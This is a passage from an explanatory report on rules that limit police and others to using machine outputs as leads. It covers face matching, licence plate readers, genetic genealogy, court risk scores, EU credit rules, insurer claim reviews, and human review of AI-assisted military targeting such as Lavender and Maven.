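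Choosing better reviewers is a more promising way to improve accuracy. White and colleagues propose testing staff on realistic candidate lists because their scores vary widely, and *Improving face identification with specialist teams* considers which passport staff should do this work. But good reviewers would still need to be protected from the influence of each other's opinions.

### Judging the faces before seeing the answer

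Making reviewers decide first does not always stop them from deferring to the system. Hua and colleagues' participants decided first and still gave up correct answers when the system disagreed. When the system was wrong, participants switched to the wrong answer 33 percent of the time if they had called their first answer a guess, and 7 percent of the time if they had felt definite about it.

Switching still helped overall, because it corrected 1,513 wrong answers and made 138 right ones wrong, a ratio of about 11 to 1. That ratio depends on the system being right 92 percent of the time. People switched at almost the same rate when the system was right (16 percent of trials) as when it was wrong (18 percent), so if the system had been right only half the time, the gains and losses would roughly have cancelled out.

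The experiment had no group that saw the system's answer first, so it can't show how much deciding first helped. For police, the main advantage of deciding first may be that it leaves a record. If an examiner writes "probably not him" and changes this to "match" after seeing the score, a supervisor or a defence lawyer can ask why.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the result

In blind review, the second examiner does not know what the first decided, and so cannot lean on that decision. Howard and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how much this helps. A single reviewer who saw no labels accepted 70 percent of same-person pairs and 19 percent of different-person pairs. If two such reviewers must both accept a match and their errors are unrelated, 49 percent of true matches and about 4 percent of false ones get through. If the second reviewer knows that the first said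 "same", the figures are about 50 and 5 percent.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from getting a second opinion, and blinding adds a little. But a second review loses about three in ten of the true matches that one reviewer would accept, and it takes up the second reviewer's time.

The estimate is also too optimistic, because some pairs of faces fool most people. On the hardest pair of different people in Carragher and Hancock's test, only 33 percent of participants answered correctly by themselves. Two blind reviewers would both have wrongly accepted that pair about 45 percent of the time (0.67 × 0.67). Face searches tend to find such pairs. The NYPD's Intelligence Division often skipped supervisor review. Doing that review blind would help prevent deference but would do little against a very close lookalike.

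### Hiding scores and criminal records

Some fingerprint examiners want to remove the scores from search results and shuffle the candidates. Experiments with faces give limited support for hiding scores. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, scores changed participants' ratings but not their accusations, and in Carragher and Hancock's, adding a score made no significant difference to accuracy.

Hiding the system's score but showing its yes-or-no answer might even backfire. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, only 10 percent of the pairs showed different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the score or only the answer, but those who saw only the answer leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident. A score near the threshold shows the reader that the pair was difficult for the system to classify.

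Shuffling also makes more work for examiners. If the right person is in the gallery, he is usually near the top of the unshuffled list, but an examiner with 200 shuffled faces must study all of them to find him. The layout matters too, and advice on it conflicts. Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing candidates one at a time, based on research with eyewitnesses. Naser and colleagues found that people who saw several rows of faces together were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for those who saw one face at a time. But their participants had to memorise the face first, although they could bring it back for comparison, so neither recommendation is based on research that closely matches an examiner's task.

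The case for hiding criminal records is stronger, because a randomly assigned conviction doubled a candidate's share of the wrong picks. The background checks that New York and Indiana use to screen out bad matches can clear somebody who was in prison at the time of the crime, but they can also make an innocent person with a record look more like the offender. Police could keep most of the benefit of these checks by having the examiner compare the faces and record a decision before anyone looks up the candidate's history.

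### Written reasons and planted faces

Requiring people to write down their reasons takes little effort, and Stewart and Kukucka recommend documenting any decision that changes after new information arrives. They did not measure whether this reduces errors. A form that asks only for reasons in favour may not help much, because an examiner who already believes in a match can always list similarities such as the nose and hairline. In the example of the ten checks, a form would protect the suspect if it asked for every check and its result, including the nine that found nothing.

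A police department could also measure its own examiners' errors instead of relying on experiments with strangers. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as someone who died before it, to real candidate lists. If an examiner picked a planted face in 6 of 50 searches, at least 12 percent of those searches would have produced a wrong choice. The planted faces would have to resemble the offender as closely as the other candidates do, or the test would be too easy.

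## Have similar rules worked outside facial recognition?

Rules that let a machine's output inform a decision but not settle it also exist for licence plate readers, DNA searches of genealogy databases, risk scores in criminal courts, and decisions about credit, benefits and insurance. They seem to work best where people can easily check whether the output is wrong before acting on it, which police who receive a face match often cannot do.

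### Licence plate readers

A licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate into text and compares it with a "hot list" of plates linked to stolen cars and suspects. Many police forces tell officers who receive an alert to read the plate themselves and confirm that it is still wanted before they stop the car. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* lists six states that require verification by law: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington.

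Officers sometimes skip these checks even when they would take only seconds. On the night of March 30, 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate. The officers in the car were holding a suspect and could not make out the plate in the dark, so they radioed the alert to others. A dispatcher confirmed that the misread number was wanted, but it belonged to a grey GMC truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. Sergeant Ja Han Kim knew this, but when he followed her and stopped behind her at a red light, he read only the first three characters of her plate. Officers pointed guns at her while Kim handcuffed her. They searched her and the car before anyone ran her full plate, which cleared her.

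Part of the problem was that each officer could assume another had read the plate. Sessions (2014) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* that the police had no policy on which officer had to read it. The city's lawyers argued that the wrong make and colour suggested stolen plates, so they treated evidence in Green's favour as a further reason to suspect her.

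The court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful. It also stated that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself create reasonable suspicion, the standard for a brief stop, which is lower than probable cause. The city had not disputed that point. The Ninth Circuit later relied partly on Green's case in *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), when it denied immunity to officers who had made another high-risk stop.

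Checking that the plate number matches does not always prevent a mistaken stop. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was driving her sister, daughter and nieces, because a scanner had matched her plate to a stolen vehicle. Newsday reports that the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with the same number on a Montana plate. Officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes, and some of the girls were in handcuffs for longer. Gilliam's lawyers alleged that officers ignored her repeated offers to show her registration, according to Atlanta Black Star.

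The city agreed to pay $1.9 million (Associated Press, *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police*, 2024). Prosecutors called the stop "unacceptable and preventable" but charged nobody (Reason, *Brickbat*, 2024). An officer who compared only the plate numbers would have confirmed this match. Checking the state on the plate, or whether the vehicle was a car or a motorcycle, would have revealed the error.

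### What plate reader audits found

The best compliance figures come from Roseville, California, where a dispatcher compares the photographed plate with the hot list and asks the agency that listed the plate whether the vehicle is still wanted. An officer who finds the car must then read its plate to the dispatcher. The Roseville Police Department reports that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts, or 71 percent, were misreads and that none of these led to a stop or an arrest. If officers had wrongly acted on 3 in every 1,000 misreads, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no such errors in 1,011. The department compiled these figures itself, but it probably did not overlook many cases, because people stopped over somebody else's car tend to complain.

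Flock Safety, which supplies the cameras, claims that they read about 93 percent of plates correctly. Even at that accuracy, 71 percent of alerts could be wrong, because wanted vehicles are rare. Suppose a million vehicles pass, 100 of them are wanted, and the cameras misread 7 percent of all plates. The cameras would correctly flag 93 wanted vehicles. If one in 300 of the 70,000 misreadings matched a plate on the hot list, they would also raise about 233 false alerts, or 71 percent of the total. Flock blamed Roseville's results partly on older hardware and on cameras placed too high and too far from the road.

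Police also choose to receive many of these false alerts. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes a man who appears to speak for Flock, saying that police want an alert even when the camera has read only some of the characters they listed. They accept many wrong results so that they miss fewer right ones, as with a face search that has no minimum score.

Officers can learn to ignore a system that produces many false alerts. Roseville's cameras keep misreading an 8 on one resident's license plate as a 9, and officers now know to disregard the resulting alerts. This spares the resident from being stopped, but an officer might also disregard a correct alert for the wanted car, whose plate does have the 9.

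A looser rule in Los Angeles requires officers to "attempt to verify" an alert before a stop. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers alerts from in-car cameras in August and September 2025. For 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched, but the vehicle turned out not to be stolen. Alerts also led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles. The inspector general did not establish how many of the 161 alerts led to a stop, although 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that police pulled over 161 innocent people.

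The police department blamed other agencies and owners for delays in clearing plates from the hot list. An officer who checks the same list again will find the same outdated entry, so the second check is hardly independent. Calling the agency that listed the plate, as in Roseville, is more likely to reveal the mistake.

The inspector general could not measure compliance reliably, because the software recorded "no action taken" whenever an officer entered nothing. That entry appeared for 4,575 of the 5,911 plates that triggered alerts. In those cases, officers may have ignored good alerts, been busy with other calls, or made stops without recording them.

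Oak Park, Illinois, kept better track of what followed an alert. Its police reported every stop to a citizens' oversight committee each month, according to the Village of Oak Park's *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2025). In a typical period, police released the driver because of data problems in at least a third of the stops, according to *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers. Results varied, and Wednesday Journal (2024) reported nine stops and eight arrests in one period.

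Austin's police reviewed their licence plate reader programme every quarter. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) found these reviews generally accurate, though some data were late or missing.

The Institute for Justice had counted at least 27 cases of mistaken stops and arrests nationwide by July 2026. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of them. Machine errors caused about a third of the cases. In the rest, people had entered wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed.

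Some of the longest detentions came after police searched for a type of car rather than a plate number. In San Diego, officers investigating an attempted carjacking had no plate, so they used software that searches by make, model and colour. It found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time. Police arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. Looking at the car again could only confirm that it was a red Alfa Romeo. Face searches have the same weakness, because a second look at the match repeats the test that produced it.

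### Genetic genealogy

In genetic genealogy, investigators upload a DNA profile from a crime scene to a genealogy database, which returns people who share some DNA with the unknown offender, often distant cousins. Genealogists then build family trees until they find somebody of the right age who lived in the right place. The US Justice Department's interim policy forbids an arrest based solely on this kind of match and requires a laboratory to compare the suspect's own DNA with the crime scene profile.

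The Department of Justice (2019) announced the policy as a balance between solving violent crimes and protecting privacy, and it took effect that November. It covers federal agencies and the local police forces that work with them or use the department's funding for these searches. TDCAA, an association of Texas prosecutors, publishes a guide that advises police to follow the policy.

The direct DNA comparison remains strong evidence even though the search selected the suspect for being related to the offender. American laboratories usually compare 20 places in the DNA. If two brothers had a 40 percent chance of matching at each place, about one pair in 90 million would match at all 20 (0.4 to the power of 20). By contrast, when facial recognition software picks out a lookalike, a witness is quite likely to mistake that person for the offender too.

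In an early case, this test protected an innocent man. In 2014, police investigating the 1996 murder of Angie Dodge in Idaho found a partial DNA match to the father of Michael Usry, a New Orleans filmmaker. Usry had connections to Idaho and had made films about killing, so he seemed a plausible suspect. Detectives got a warrant for his DNA, and the laboratory ruled him out about a month later. After a face match, police might have made an arrest based on coincidences like these.

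Since the policy took effect, there appears to be no publicly known case of police arresting someone on a genealogy match alone. Nobody seems to have audited these investigations, so this is weaker evidence than a measured compliance rate. But investigators have good reasons to do the DNA test. They can often take DNA from a discarded cup, a laboratory can produce a result in days, and prosecutors will want it for the trial anyway. Many of the crimes are decades old, so a short delay rarely matters.

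Investigators seem to have been less careful with the parts of the policy that protect other people's privacy. The policy allows searches only in databases that tell users about police access. After the murders of four University of Idaho students in 2022, the FBI searched MyHeritage, whose terms barred such use, according to a 2025 New York Times report on unsealed testimony. Lawyers for Bryan Kohberger, who later pleaded guilty to the murders, argued in *Response to State's Notice of Intent* (2023) that the agencies had to follow the federal policy and were withholding details of the search. The judge declined to exclude the evidence. The Intercept reported in 2023 that genealogists had used a loophole on another site, GEDmatch, to see people who had opted out of police searches.

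Police relied on more than genealogy to arrest Kohberger. They had phone records and footage of a car like his. They had also tested rubbish from his parents' home and found DNA from the probable father of the man who left DNA at the scene. They compared Kohberger's own DNA with the sample from the scene only after arresting him, and it matched.

This case supports the idea that investigators comply more because they have a cheap, decisive test than because they respect the policy. They took care to avoid arresting the wrong man but broke a rule that would have deprived them of leads. Penalties may also matter, because a wrongful murder arrest would bring far more trouble than searching the wrong database.

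### Risk scores in court

Judges who use risk scores have no comparable test. COMPAS, a commercial tool, uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to questions to estimate how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS scores violated his right to due process.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores when sentencing, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether a defendant can be supervised safely outside prison. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

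The court also required written warnings with every score. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the warnings cover the tool's secret formula, the limits of its validation and concerns about bias. They must also tell judges that the scores describe groups of similar offenders and that the tool's makers did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings are more detailed than "investigative lead only", but a judge could formally comply while giving the score just as much weight, because almost every case contains some other fact that could justify a long sentence. The most obvious one, the defendant's criminal record, is already part of the score, so the judge may count the same convictions twice. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, law professor Christopher Slobogin predicts that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence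 much less likely.

Nobody seems to have measured whether Wisconsin's judges changed their sentencing after the ruling. A study would have to compare similar defendants sentenced with and without a score, because nobody can tell from a judge's stated reasons what the sentence would have been without the score. Judges also get little feedback, because when a person with a high score goes to prison, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime outside.

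Judges in Kentucky departed from the scores in the other direction. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

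This law was meant to make judges rely on the machine more, whereas an "investigative lead only" rule is meant to make people rely on it less. The judges' resistance therefore doesn't show that a warning would have restrained them, but it does show that people can resist a rule that conflicts with their incentives until it loses its effect. Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a crime, but they will probably never find out if they detain someone harmless.

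It is harder to tell whether the judges were wrong to resist. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants rose along with releases, so the judges' caution had some basis. But they may have applied it unevenly. Alex Albright's 2019 study of the same law found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Virginia's judges partly followed the risk scores. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but they detected no overall fall in imprisonment or reoffending. The judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than the tool implied. Youth raises a person's predicted risk, but many judges also think it makes the person less to blame. The judges were weighing blame, which the tool did not measure, and that is a legitimate reason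 to depart from its prediction.

### Credit and benefits in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a broad sole-basis rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

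A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidance, saying that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and that token approval does not count. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

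The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 because it made no loans, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

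The court considered how much influence an output has in practice, whatever its label. A similar approach to face matches would measure how often detectives arrest the person an examiner names, regardless of whether the report calls that name a lead. Article 22 mostly does not apply to the police, because a separate EU directive covers their use of data, and the AI Act has its own rules on face matches. The court did not say what share of decisions must follow a score before a lender is drawing strongly on it.

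From 2014, software in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks had little time for each person, and some feared that a supervisor would question a change. A rate this low is a good reason to check a sample of cases by hand, though it does not prove that the clerks were careless, because the software might usually have been right. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

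### Insurers' doctors

American health insurance provides a clear example of human review that was mostly a formality. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's software flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on the company's approved list for the patient's diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

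That adds up to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, the same reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna would have had to pay those doctors, and every denial they reversed would have cost it more. Cigna replied that the system handled routine claims for care patients had already received and helped doctors get paid faster.

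Patients could have exposed the mistakes by appealing, but Cigna expected only about 5 percent to do so. Many of the bills were small, and an appeal takes time. If 10 percent of 300,000 denials were wrong and 5 percent of those patients appealed, the company would learn of 1,500 of its 30,000 errors.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns software that predicts how long elderly patients need nursing care after leaving hospital. The patients' lawyers allege that 90 percent of appealed coverage denials were overturned. That is not the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the software's prediction. That target gave staff a reason to accept the prediction even when they thought it was wrong. UnitedHealth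 says the software is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

In 2025, federal judges allowed parts of the lawsuits against both companies to continue. Since 2024, private insurers in Medicare, the federal programme for older people, have had to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm's prediction alone. Under a California law that took effect in 2025, only a licensed professional can issue a denial based on medical necessity. Neither rule sets a minimum time for the review. Regulators could find out how long reviews take by asking insurers for the same timing records that ProPublica obtained.

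### Which features go with compliance

The table separates searches for a plate number from searches for a type of car, because they fail differently.

| Setting | Second test | Cost and time | Who performs it | Who learns of an error | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate number | Strong for misreads, weak for outdated lists | Usually seconds | The officer, ideally with a dispatcher | The officer, often within minutes | Good in Roseville, uncertain in Los Angeles |
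| Type of car | Weak if the officer only looks again | Seconds to look, days to investigate | The detective | The suspect, sometimes after weeks in jail | Known wrongful arrests, no rate |
| Genetic genealogy | Very strong | Days, at a modest cost | A laboratory | The detective, usually before an arrest | Apparently good for the DNA test, worse for privacy |
| Risk scores | None that is decisive | A judge's time | The judge | Often nobody, if the person is detained | Unmeasured in Wisconsin, scores often overridden in Kentucky |
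| Credit and benefits | A review of the file | Minutes or more per case | The lender's or agency's own staff | The applicant, if told the reason | Almost no changes in Poland |
| Insurance denials | A review of medical records | Minutes of a doctor's time | The insurer's own doctors | The patient, if he or she appeals | Poor at Cigna, as reported |

The strength of the second test seems to matter most. A DNA comparison gives a clear result that a detective can't easily explain away, while a judge or a claims doctor can usually find some reason to accept the machine's output. But people don't always use a strong test when they have one. Kim could have cleared Green by reading the seven characters on the license plate, and the officers in Aurora could have checked the state on the plate, but they didn't.

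The expense of a check matters most when the organisation paying for it also gains from skipping it. An insurer that skips the check saves a doctor's time and the price of the treatment, whereas a police force that skips a DNA test saves very little and may lose the case. Having time does not by itself make people check carefully, since Kim had time at the red light and judges can often postpone a sentence.

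These rules work better when one named person is responsible for the check and someone else confirms it. In San Francisco, nobody had a clear duty to read the license plate, while in Roseville the officer has to read it aloud to a dispatcher. An outside laboratory is a stronger check because its staff can do their work without believing the detective's theory.

Early feedback also seems to make people more careful. A driver stopped over the wrong plate can prove the mistake at the roadside, so officers see their errors. Insurers don't learn that a denial was wrong if the patient never appeals. The comparison covers only five fields, and the features tend to occur together, so it can't show how much each one contributes.

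A face match has few of the features that go with good compliance, but detectives can sometimes add them. Fingerprints or DNA from the scene can be nearly as decisive as the confirming DNA test in a genealogy case, and an employer's records can clear a suspect in a day. Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for pending test results. A rule requiring them to wait for any such results would have little downside besides delay.

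## Could such a rule hold back action on advanced AI recommendations?

A face match gives a detective a name, but the detective must still build the rest of the case. A more capable system could also search the phone records, suggest a motive and draft the warrant application. A sole-basis rule would then forbid very little, because the AI's recommendation would rarely be the only grounds for an arrest.

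Two other fields already use such software under a rule that a person must decide. The US and Israeli militaries say that people make the final decision on targets that software proposes, and in some programming tools the user must approve each command before an AI agent runs it. In both fields there is evidence that people approved proposals with little checking, though the military evidence is disputed.

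### What changes when the output includes reasons

After a face match, evidence counts as independent if it would have come out the same without the match. A phone record that an AI system cites can pass this test, provided the reviewer opens the record itself and doesn't rely on the system's description. But the system also chose which records to cite, and it can leave out the rest. Suppose it searched 50 records about an innocent person and cited only the five that looked incriminating by chance. A reviewer who opened those five would see no sign of a mistake. To catch it, the reviewer would have to look at the other 45 or search somewhere the system had not.

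Organisations will probably use AI to check AI, since people can't read everything. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose one system makes 500 wrong recommendations, and a second catches 90 percent of the errors it does not share. If the systems share no errors, 50 get through. If they share 70 percent, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated database, 365 get through, including all 350 shared errors. The reviewer may then treat the second system's agreement as corroboration, as detectives have done when a witness picked out the lookalike that software had already suggested.

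The volume of recommendations is a separate problem. The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to the reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media (2026). Checking 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or a day's work for more than 100 people.

The reviewer may also be a worse judge than the system. A face examiner's doubts are useful because examiners are fairly accurate on their own. If the system is nearly always right when it and the reviewer disagree, the reviewer's doubts are weak evidence of a mistake, and acting on them may do more harm than good.

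### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer who looks for independent evidence stops 300 of the wrong ones, but also blocks 475 of the 9,500 sound ones. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary stops 50 wrong ones and blocks the same number of sound ones. We can use these invented figures to work out when each check does more good than harm.

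Let blocking a sound recommendation cost 1 unit, and let a wrong action cost C units. A check pays if:

wrong actions stopped × C > sound actions blocked × 1

For the reviewer with independent evidence, 300 × C must exceed 475, so C must be more than about 1.6. For the reviewer who reads the summary, 50 × C must exceed 475, so C must be more than 9.5.

| | No check | Summary only | Independent evidence |
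|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 500 | 450 | 200 |
| Sound actions blocked | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| Share of actions taken that are wrong | 5% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| How much worse a wrong action must be for the check to pay | – | 9.5 times | 1.6 times |

If a wrong action is 100 times as bad as blocking a sound one, reading the summary is still worthwhile and saves 4,525 units overall. A check that uses independent evidence saves 29,525, so an organisation that only reads the summary gives up most of the benefit.

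Counting staff time makes the better check less attractive. At 30 minutes each, 10,000 independent checks take 5,000 hours, while reading 10,000 summaries for a minute each takes 167. If an hour counts as a tenth of a unit, the break-even points become about 3.3 and 9.8. The independent check is still worthwhile at a much lower ratio, but the organisation pays for the hours, while a wrong action may harm someone else. Health insurers faced a similar choice when they decided how long their doctors should spend on a claim.

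The break-even points also rise as the system improves. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones the reviewer stops, and f the share of sound ones the reviewer blocks, the check pays when:

C > (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × d)

If the system's error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and the reviewers perform as before, the break-even points rise to about 17 with independent evidence and 100 with the summary. A useful check can therefore become harmful as the system improves, unless reviewers block fewer sound recommendations or check only the most dangerous actions.

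### The case against relying on human review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and finds three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some let officials overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the weakest, because a person already makes the final decision in most of the controversial cases and a token human review satisfies them.

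He thinks the other approaches fail too, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. They accept bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations can make them trust advice more even when it is wrong. None of the policies he studied defined what would make oversight meaningful.

Green's more serious objection is that these rules can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. Politicians and the public hear that a person will catch the mistakes, so they worry less about how many the tool makes. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision gets the blame, despite having had little control over how the system worked.

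The British government responded to evidence of bias in a face-matching algorithm by pointing to police training, but some investigators turned out not to know the basic rule.

But Green may overstate the limits of human review. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and Roseville's dispatchers reportedly caught every misread licence plate. People can oversee a machine well if they can check its output against something else. Green would keep human review, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

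Research on human and AI pairs further supports his argument. Vaccaro and colleagues' *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that the pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though they usually did better than people working alone. The losses appeared mainly in decisions, which are what a lead-only rule concerns, and in tasks where the AI was better than people. Where people were better, the pairs tended to do better than either alone.

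This suggests that a rule can suit an early version of a system but not a later one. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by the Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. An analyst who overruled that version would usually have been right. If a newer version identifies objects better than analysts do, routinely overruling it would make the results worse.

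Medicine shows how large the gap can become. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20 percent, but they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*) and would probably have done better with them.

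Suppose that doctors with such aids solved 40 percent of these cases and the system solved 80 percent, and that the doctors' mistakes were unrelated to the system's. Out of 100 cases, only the system would be right in about 48, and only the doctor would be right in about 8. A doctor who always insisted on his own diagnosis would lose six correct diagnoses for each one he saved.

Microsoft tested the doctors and the system separately, so its results don't show how well doctors would review the system's answers. Doctors might overrule it rarely, and do so when it is wrong. A hospital could also have the doctor order a biopsy before surgery, so that the decision depends on the biopsy result and not on whether the doctor or the system is the better diagnostician.

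### Why some actions need an answerable person

Accuracy is only part of the argument for a human decision. Some actions, such as a missile strike, can't be reversed on appeal. Some decisions also depend on values that people dispute, such as how much to blame a teenager for a crime, and a more accurate prediction of reoffending would not settle that.

A person can also be held accountable for the result. A court can ask a detective why he left out an alibi, and a chief can dismiss him. Nobody can discipline software, and its vendor can say the customer made the decision.

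Green's point about blame limits this argument. A reviewer who has seconds to decide and only the AI's summary to read can't fairly be held responsible for the outcome, but the manager or commander who set that pace can. Someone is answerable in a useful sense only if they had the power to delay the action and enough information to know when to.

The argument also applies only to the few decisions that involve irreversible or contested actions. If 200 of the 10,000 recommendations in the example concern such actions, checking each of those for 30 minutes takes 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for checking all of them. The argument gives no reason to have a person approve the other 9,800.

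### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

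At that speed, 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours. They would catch hardly any errors, because a male civilian whom the system had mistaken for a militant would pass. More time would not have helped much if the reviewers had kept asking the same question.

The Israeli military denied the allegations. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In effect, the military says it had a rule much like "investigative lead only", while the officers say people did not follow it. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, media investigations have found too little corroboration of AI-recommended targets in Gaza. Nobody outside the military has been able to examine the strike files, so the rate of compliance is unknown.

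### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is one every 86 seconds. Two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab that day. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat.

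The mistake started in a US database that listed the site as a military facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. A July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports that the military reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

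The target-development platform contained warnings that intelligence was out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", sources told CNN in a report carried by KEYT, a local television station.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's internal review, Maven included the site among its recommended targets and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some of them had expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence, according to Erfan (2026), whose newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, also draws on Bloomberg.

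Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting problems in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the analysts who compiled the target list over many years. The law professor Rebecca Crootof blames the Pentagon rather than AI in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). Maven also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Claude's role in this strike, if any, is unknown, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

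These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People put the error into the database and failed to correct it, Maven passed it on, and some staff may have been reassured because Maven gave no warning. Green describes this as a form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them. Commanders at Minab also seem to have ignored the alerts they did get.

The military already had a norm against acting on a single lead. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the first image and intelligence on a target are "just the start" and that targeters don't strike based solely on them. The military also had a formal process for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it was optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made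 the final decision. If he is right, the military followed the rule that humans decide, but this did not protect the children.

Albergotti writes that public information, including Iranian business listings, showed a school at the site. A simple search outside the military's databases could have found this in minutes, but nobody seems to have had a clear duty to do one. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, and Erfan reports that their team at the responsible command had shrunk from ten people to one.

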